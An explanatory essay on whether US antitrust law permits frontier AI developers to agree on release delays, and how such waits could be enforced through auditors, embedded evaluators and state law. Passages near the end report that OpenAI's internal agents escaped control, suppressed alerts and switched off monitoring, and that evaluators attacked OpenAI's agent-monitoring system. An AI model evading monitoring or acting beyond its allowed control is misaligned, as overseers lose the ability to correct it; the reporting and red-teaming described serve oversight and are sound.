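Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in a guide to agreements on pacing AI.

A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement, written or unwritten, in which two or more companies committed to a common plan. Two developers that each decide on their own to wait have not made an agreement, even if they wait for the same reason. A restriction of output is an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce, develop or offer for sale. An agreement between two labs to hold back finished models for 30 days seems to be one, because customers have fewer models to choose from that month.

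Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means that once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the court condemns it without considering any justification. Agreements to restrict output are usually in this group. In his June 2026 analysis of pausing, Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football in which the Supreme Court said that courts "ordinarily" condemn such agreements per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

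The word "ordinarily" allows some exceptions. In the football case, the Court applied the rule of reason because a league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, but it still struck down the limits on televised games.

A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. Felstead thinks a company's lawyers might advise against a pause for these reasons alone, even if they expected to win after years in court.

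### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

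The society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was bad for its industry, because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

AI developers who agreed to wait would be making an argument very similar to the engineers', that they should race less because racing makes their products unsafe. A court might therefore refuse to count safety as a benefit even under the rule of reason. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. The point about who bears the risk is less persuasive, since the people on a collapsing bridge didn't hire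 the engineer either. The scale of the possible harm and the narrowness of the rule are better distinctions. The engineers banned all competitive bidding indefinitely, while a wait could last 30 days and apply only to models that failed a particular test.

### Four ways to arrange a wait

The legal risk depends on how the developers organise the delay. The table follows Felstead's analysis.

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Antitrust risk |
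|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | No | Low |
| All the developers sign an agreement | Yes | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor | Arguably | Lower than for a signed agreement, but real |
| A statute requires the wait | No, they are obeying the law | Little or none |

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research is a decision by one company, so it raises little legal concern. The same would be true if OpenAI added a 30-day wait to its own safety framework. But a clause that took effect only once named competitors had adopted it would be riskier, because it looks like an offer, and a plaintiff could describe each competitor's adoption as an acceptance.

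A signed agreement carries the most legal risk. A court could treat it as a "naked" restriction, meaning one that isn't part of a larger joint project. As Felstead points out, the features that make a pause work are also evidence against it. Commitments, notification duties, compliance checks and penalties for leaving all help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Making the agreement vaguer could reduce the legal risk, but it would also make the pause less effective.

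A wait triggered by a rival's announcement might look even worse than a general pause, during which nobody sells the new capability. If Lab B promises to stay out of the market for 30 days after Lab A announces, Lab A may have that market to itself for a month, and a court could see this as two competitors taking turns. Making Lab A wait as well would help, and would also reduce the incentive to rush.

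With a shared auditor, no developer promises anything to another. But each one signs knowing that a competitor's failed test can stop its own release, so the separate contracts together act like a joint restriction. Recent cases on pricing software suggest where courts might draw the line. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts made liability depend on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. By analogy, an auditor that tested each model and reported only to its developer would be fairly safe. But coordinated pausing requires the auditor to tell Lab B that Lab A failed a test, which would mean passing on a competitor's non-public information.

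A statute largely removes the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. The government's voluntary 30-day review does not give them the same protection. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of several companies that would each like to offer the government more than 30 days but fear losing ground if they act alone. An agreement among them to offer 60 days could be illegal, even though officials would welcome it.

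### The argument that existing law is enough

Some antitrust experts think developers already have the freedom they need to collaborate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. An article on the legal site Mondaq quotes him and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who also considers existing law sufficient. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* similarly argues that several existing routes give companies more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

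This view has a basis in doctrine, since courts use the rule of reason when a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project. Holland & Knight expects a court to see a collective promise to slow down very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

An agreed delay could fall between these. Suppose Labs A and B agree to test each other's unreleased models for dangerous hacking skills, and to release neither until the tests are finished. They could argue that the delay makes the testing possible and that customers get a better product. Because they would be arguing that the agreement improves what they sell, they would avoid the engineers' mistake of arguing that competition is bad. The outcome would still be uncertain, but their case would be much stronger than one for a bare promise to wait.

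The labs would have to show that the tests needed the whole delay. If testing took 10 days and the agreement barred release for 30, the other 20 days would be hard to justify. A fixed period is easier for outsiders to check, but a delay that ended when the tests did would be easier to defend in court.

The optimists mostly discuss joint testing and sharing warnings, and they are probably right about those. Felstead's caution seems justified because he is discussing a commitment to stop. Kanter said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, which suggests he would not be sympathetic to an agreed delay.

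### The waiver debate of 2026

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reported. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on limits to development, possibly including limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver for conversations would not obviously protect an agreement on any of those limits.

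OpenAI's Chris Lehane disagreed that the company needed a waiver to talk with Anthropic and Google about safety, which he said the three had been working on together for several weeks. He did not say that they could agree on release dates.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but his agency would help enforce the law against any agreed delay. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

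The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, then head of its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work, but he invited frontier developers to bring him concrete concerns and said they "would get a meeting." The department was also reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* described resistance among lawmakers too. By October the request looked broader than Amodei's phrase suggested. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

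Some evidence suggests that AI companies do fear antitrust law. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. If companies avoid discussing a shared threat from foreign copying, they are unlikely to discuss delaying their own products. Still, antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to slow down, and Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

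Private lawsuits are a real risk for developers that agree to wait. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new suit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress. A waiver from the Justice Department and the FTC would offer limited protection, because the agencies can promise not to sue but cannot stop customers or states from suing. Only Congress can create an exemption that binds everyone.

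### Why a warning is safer than a release date

Ferguson's critics and supporters both point to a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC, issued when companies were afraid to warn competitors about hackers. The agencies said that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." The statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, which helps a company protect itself but reveals little about a competitor's prices, costs, output or plans.

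A release date differs from safety information because it is part of a company's commercial plans. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a kind of prompt gets past its safeguards, OpenAI can fix the same weakness in its own models and still launch whenever it likes. But when Anthropic offers to hold its model until June if OpenAI does the same, the two companies are discussing when customers can buy their models.

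Some useful safety messages combine technical information with a commitment, such as a promise to test similar models after a warning and delay any that fail. The warning and the test method fit the 2014 approach fairly well, but the promise to delay does not. Developers could reduce the legal risk by sharing only the technical information and deciding separately how to respond. They would then lose the assurance that others will wait, which is the reason for coordinating.

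In 2015 Congress put the protection for sharing cyber threat information into law, so private plaintiffs could not challenge the sharing either. That law does not cover agreed delays to AI releases. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives its current expiry date as 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has voted to extend it to 2035 in an annual defence bill, which had not become law by the start of December.

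Two other routes don't help much. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and damages are limited. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a planned agreement. That might suit a standing arrangement, but reviews often take months, so a company could not wait for one after a rival's announcement.

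### New guidance on competitor collaboration

From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew these in December 2024. Ferguson dissented, so his scepticism of an exemption does not necessarily extend to guidance. The agencies began work on a replacement in 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as under way in July.

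No replacement appears to have come out by early December 2026. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes. It does not concern agreements between competitors.

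New guidelines would cover an agreed delay only if the agencies chose to address one. Felstead hopes the agencies will describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. This would be useful because judges sometimes find agency guidance persuasive, though the guidance would not bind them.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

The most direct answer is a bill that Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Schiff's office (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), presents the bill mainly as a way to share information about Chinese distillation and other threats. Google supports the bill, and a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) quotes the company praising the bill's rules for sharing threat intelligence.

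Section 3(a)(2) of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) protects agreements to reduce listed security risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI. It also covers agreements on development, training and internal use. The listed risks include help with biological or offensive cyber weapons, loss of human control over AI, and AI self-improvement that could lead to such harms.

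Suppose Labs A and B agreed that neither would release a model able to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack until 30 days after one of them announced such a model. Under the bill, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction before the waiting period began. They would not have to wait for a reply, so the period could begin the same day.

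If someone sued, the labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows only an insubstantial part of their action to serve another purpose. This could be a problem for a wait triggered by a rival's announcement, because the first company to announce gains a month without competition. Internal emails welcoming that month would be damaging evidence. The exemption also would not cover a wait after every impressive announcement, because some advances, such as better essay writing, pose none of the listed risks.

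The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, whatever the companies intended. One of those risks is a hostile country developing or deploying AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. An administration that believed a delay would help China catch up could therefore try to end it.

Officials could not release the notice, even under freedom-of-information law. That protects companies from revealing a dangerous capability too early. But unless the companies announced the agreement, the public might not know that competitors had agreed to withhold a product, and customers could hardly challenge it.

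A Just Security article considers abuse of these protections highly unlikely. This is not an independent assessment, because the article comes from people connected with the Law Reform Institute, which contributed to the bill. Still, the burden of proof is a serious safeguard. It may even be too strict for cautious lawyers, who would have to predict whether a court would accept their client's motives.

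A similar amendment that Representative Bob Latta offered to the defence bill in June would have given weaker protection. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) covers exchanging information to coordinate a delay but does not expressly cover an agreement to delay. It also withholds immunity if the attorney general or the FTC decides that the companies' conduct is unreasonably anticompetitive.

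*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption may not have survived, as the Senate failed to open debate on its version of the bill in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the bill as still under negotiation on 1 December, with attention on chip exports to China. The Banks–Schiff bill does not appear to have become law either. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

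### European Union law

EU competition law is broader in one respect. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so companies can break it by coordinating without a formal deal. According to Mayer Brown, a senior European Commission official confirmed in 2026 that exchanging information can be enough, though the official was discussing pricing software. Article 101 also lists limits on "technical development" among its examples of forbidden conduct, and that description fits a joint slowdown fairly well.

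Article 101 has an exception that companies can invoke even for a serious restriction. They have to show that their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A short delay for joint safety tests might qualify if the tests made better products possible. An agreement meant only to slow progress would have more trouble meeting the first condition.

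A US exemption would not apply in Europe. American developers who agreed to delay a model worldwide would also have to comply with EU law, or else leave Europe out of the agreement and release the model there first.

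## Enforcing a wait without a regulator

Developers that can lawfully agree to wait still have to hold each other to the agreement. Without a regulator, someone else has to notice suspected breaches and judge whether they were breaches. A developer must also lose more from a breach than it gains.

A general release is visible the same day, because the developer wants customers to know about it, but internal use leaves no public trace. If Anthropic's researchers started using a new model on the third day of the company's 14-day wait, outsiders might notice only months later that the next Claude had come out slightly early, which could have many other explanations. Catching the breach would take someone inside the company who could see which models the researchers had used and for what.

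Even when a release is public, someone may need to judge whether it broke the waiting period, because a developer can call a strong new model a minor update or claim that a rival's announcement never met the agreed definition. If everyone accepts that there was a breach, the developer still loses nothing unless somebody responds.

### When waiting pays

When two developers repeatedly choose whether to wait, each can respond to a breach by refusing to wait in future. Game theory gives a condition for when this threat is enough to keep both waiting. Let *T* be what a developer earns in a period when it alone breaks the wait, *R* what each earns when both wait, and *P* what each earns when neither does, with *T* > *R* > *P*. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next period's earnings compared with this period's.

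Suppose both developers begin by waiting, and each gives up waiting for good once it sees the other break the agreement. A developer that always waits earns *R* every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks the wait earns *T* once and *P* in every later period, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as profitable when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, δ has to be at least 2/4, or 0.5.

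That assumes the rival notices after one period. If it takes *k* periods to notice, the developer that broke the wait earns *T* in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). If a breach takes three periods to detect, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79.

Ordinary impatience has little effect on whether a company waits. A company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a monthly δ of about 0.99, so with these payoffs it would keep waiting even if a breach could go unnoticed for seven years. The chance that one developer will soon win the contest for good, leaving nobody able to punish it, can lower δ much more. The next table ignores ordinary discounting and sets δ equal to the chance that the contest continues for another month.

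| Chance each month that the contest ends | δ | Slowest detection at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 13 months |
| 10% | 0.90 | 6 months |
| 20% | 0.80 | 3 months |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1 month |
| 60% | 0.40 | Waiting never pays |

The payoffs are made up, and they probably make the wait look easier to sustain than it would be, because a developer that thinks it is close to winning expects to gain more from breaking it. If *T* is 9 instead of 5, δ has to be at least 0.75 even when the rival notices within a month.

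RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more detailed model, in which two states race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As the rivals come to believe that AGI is near, less time remains to punish cheating and verification becomes less effective. Only penalties tied to what happens after AGI may still deter them then.

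In RAND's model, fear of catastrophe helps deter cheating, because a state that expects to share in a disaster is less willing to risk one. This fear is a weaker deterrent for a state that cheats simply to be first, and probably also for a developer that thinks its own AI is safe and its rival's is not.

RAND's players are states, so the result may not carry over exactly to companies. Restraint should be easier between companies than between governments, because a company can be sued and its employees can leave for a competitor and talk. But RAND also finds that a state cannot prove it is complying if it cannot see what its own AI industry is doing, and this seems to apply directly to companies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed over the Hugging Face attack, notes OpenAI's claim that it learned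 it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A developer in that position could break a wait without knowing it.

### Two waits that people kept

People who find flaws in other companies' software commonly tell the maker in private and publish the details after 90 days, whether or not a fix is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014 to find such flaws, did much to establish this deadline. No law requires it. It works because the finder can publish without the maker's consent, though the maker can ask for more time. Once the details are out, attackers can use them and customers want to know why there is no fix.

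In January 2015, Google enforced its deadline by publishing an unpatched flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained publicly, and Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers with a fix on the way. By 2020, Google was reporting that software makers met the deadline for nearly all the flaws its team found.

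The finder of a software flaw can enforce a disclosure deadline alone. It can see whether the date has passed, can usually tell whether a fix exists, and can impose the penalty by publishing the flaw, which takes almost no effort. Rival AI developers have no comparable way to enforce a wait. If Lab B breaks a 30-day wait, its model is already on sale, and Lab A holds no secret whose publication would hurt B. An AI wait would also be more demanding, because the developer would have to hold back a product it could be selling, whereas a disclosure deadline makes a software company hurry with a repair its customers want anyway.

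The other precedent is closer, because the people who waited were holding back their own work. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted just over a year, until 40 researchers declared it over on 23 January 2013.

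Funders and governments were involved throughout. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams' work. A US government advisory board had asked the journals to leave out key details, but changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. That month the US government published a new policy for overseeing risky research on dangerous germs. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 had called for a longer pause, and the researchers waited for governments to settle the conditions for resuming. Even in their January 2013 letter, the researchers told colleagues in the United States, or with US funding, to wait until the US government had finished its rules, which it did the next month.

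The H5N1 pause was therefore voluntary at the start, but ending it depended on public bodies, and researchers who ignored it would have been defying their funders. When the US government wanted a longer pause, it halted new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses from October 2014 to December 2017.

No breach of the H5N1 researchers' 2012 pause seems to have come to light. They had little to gain from secret work because scientists advance by publishing, and their experiments needed specialised laboratories that governments already inspected. A frontier AI developer benefits directly from secret work if a new model speeds up research on its successor. Its funders are investors, who mostly want the product on sale. AI developers could easily announce a similar pause, but they would lack the arrangements that made the H5N1 pause hold.

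### Substitutes for a regulator

Developers and their critics have suggested several ways to replace a regulator. Most of them need a court or a government somewhere.

| Substitute | Who would notice a breach | What the breach would cost | Role of public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises conditional on rivals' conduct | Rivals, but only for public releases | Rivals stop waiting too | None, if the promises are lawful |
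| Contract with a shared auditor | The auditor | Damages or a forfeited deposit | Courts enforce the contract |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator | Bad publicity | None, unless a developer refuses access |
| Customers, cloud providers and insurers | Customers and hosts, for public releases | Lost sales, hosting or cover | Liability law, for insurers |
| Lawsuit by a state attorney general | Employees, or officials with subpoenas | Penalties and court orders | The whole process |

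A developer can put the threat from the game into practice by promising to wait only while its rivals do. This needs no outside help, and the threat is believable because a developer whose rival has released early wants to release anyway. But the punishment hurts the public, since both models then come out early. With several companies, it also hurts those that kept their word. If Lab B breaks the wait and Lab A stops waiting in response, Lab C must either release early too or lose customers. The threat has no effect on Chinese and open-weight developers who never joined.

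Rivals do respond to each other's promises. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. No law required either pledge. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei describes a similar effect in recruiting. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. But OpenAI's evaluators have since received much less access than Altman's words suggested, and Anthropic has no sensible way to retaliate, because removing its own evaluators would not hurt OpenAI. A promise to wait a fixed number of days would be harder to weaken than a promise of access.

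Under a contract with a shared auditor, each developer could put down a deposit and lose it if the auditor caught it breaking the wait. In the earlier example, if δ is 0.7 and a breach takes three months to notice, waiting is worth 10 and breaking the wait about 12.1, so the threat of retaliation is not enough. If the auditor can take the deposit only while the contest is still going on, the deposit has to be at least 6.1, or about two months of what the developer earns by waiting. If the auditor could take it even after somebody had won, 2.1 would be enough. RAND recommends this kind of penalty, which still applies after AGI arrives.

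A developer that owed the payment would probably dispute it. American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty in a contract unless it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and Lab A's loss from Lab B releasing ten days early would be hard to estimate. An arbitrator could settle the dispute faster than a court, but if the developer still refused to pay, only a court could force it to.

The auditor also needs enough access to both companies. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An auditor could still cover both companies by sending separate teams if the rule applied only to individuals, but not if it applied to whole organisations.

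Customers are a weak substitute for a regulator. They can see an early release, but most of them want the new model, and few would stop buying from OpenAI because a release came ten days early. Governments might be stricter because they can make a safety promise a condition of a contract, though that is also a use of public authority. They would still need to know whether the promise was true. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, including when governments buy AI for high-stakes uses.

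Cloud providers have more power, since frontier developers rent much of their computing from them. A provider could refuse to offer a model before an agreed date. But Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google competes with both developers, so none of the three is neutral. Providers would also struggle to police internal use. They can tell that a customer is using thousands of chips, but a training run looks much the same whichever model wrote its code.

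An insurer could charge less to developers that keep a waiting period, or require an outside inspection as a condition of cover. But its incentive to do so depends on developers being liable for harm. A breach that harms nobody leads to no claim, and a catastrophe could cost more than an insurer can pay. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for carelessness but does not think liability is enough by itself.

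### What evaluators can see so far

Enforcing a wait on internal use requires someone inside the company. A few outside evaluators have started to get access since September, but they had to negotiate for it. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control." By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic replied that the account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

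Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Three of the arrangements have fairly detailed terms.

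| Evaluator | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
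| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) states that the organization's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests OpenAI turned down. METR's work at OpenAI concerns a single large training run, and a second assessment is still under negotiation. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

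Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. This response is partly fair, but Altman promised access like an employee's without waiting for such standards.

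Talking to employees matters because they are often the first to know when a company bends a rule. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the terms, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. All three now say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

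METR looks fairly well placed to check a wait at Anthropic, because Anthropic cannot veto its findings about the company's practices, and whether researchers were kept off a new model for 14 days is a question about those practices. The job is also much smaller than most of what evaluators do. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To check a wait, an evaluator mostly needs the date training ended, which a fingerprint filed with an auditor could establish, and a log of who used the model afterwards. Deciding whether a logged task was safety work or research on the next model would take longer.

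The logs have to be reliable, which is not certain. METR reported in October that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company itself has said that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

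OpenAI's terms would work badly for a wait on internal use, if it ever adopted one. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If Transluce happened to discover that researchers were using a model too early, its agreement would stop it from telling the public, because a model still waiting for release is internal-only. Transluce could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the complete findings.

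People who find software flaws can enforce the 90-day rule because they can publish without permission. OpenAI has borrowed part of this practice. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for assessors call for time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Its November protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". But in software the finder sets the deadline, whereas OpenAI also decides what the finder may look at. An evaluator with modest access and a firm right to publish after, say, 30 days might do more to enforce a wait than one with full access who needed permission to publish.

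Evaluators also need enough financial independence to disagree with the developer. Anthropic will pay Accenture, one of its evaluators, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic gives Accenture and its other newer partners less access than it gives METR and keeps more control over what they publish. That is a reasonable way to start with an untried partner, but it means outsiders should not treat "embedded evaluator" as a single standard of independence.

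### What California can enforce

Evaluators can embarrass a developer, but they cannot fine it or order it to stop. California's attorney general can ask a court to do both. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, does not require developers to wait or to meet a set standard before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

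For a waiting period, the law's most important duty is that large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. The law protects some employees who report violations. Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of these publishing and reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

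SB 53 can turn a voluntary wait into an enforceable one. If a developer wrote a 30-day wait into its framework and released a model on day 10, the attorney general could sue over the breach without showing that the model was dangerous. It therefore matters which document contains the wait. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Mowshowitz criticises as one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also has a separate document for the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers released models, and internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight. Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day wait in an essay. Unless Anthropic also puts the wait in its SB 53 framework, breaking it would probably not violate the law's duty to follow that framework.

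The law has two other weaknesses as a way to enforce waits. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, far below the two months of earnings that the deposit in the earlier example required. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could apparently drop a 14-day wait, use the new model at once, and publish its reasons after the 14 days would have ended.

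California's older laws reach further. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The complaint's caption lists both laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. If the court accepts that reasoning, a developer that publicly promised to wait and secretly did not could face a similar claim, whichever document contained the promise. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away the profit would deter developers much better than a fixed fine, because it directly reduces what they gain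 by breaking their word. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, that it has been open about the incident, and that it will keep working with Bonta's office.

The case also shows how slow this route is. Bonta sued four months after the attack, longer than any wait that developers have adopted or Amodei has proposed as a starting point. His office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. METR's staff at Anthropic have no legal powers, but may well see more than that in an ordinary week. An attorney general would be in a much stronger position if they could start from an evaluator's published report.

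One of the few bodies known to have delayed a frontier developer's releases is also backed by public authority. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had also held up models, and that the company had not pushed back. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports this testimony, found it encouraging but noted that little is known about when and why the committee acted. The group also doubts that OpenAI's non-profit parent oversees the business as independently as the company's restructuring agreements intended. OpenAI made those agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge the restructuring.
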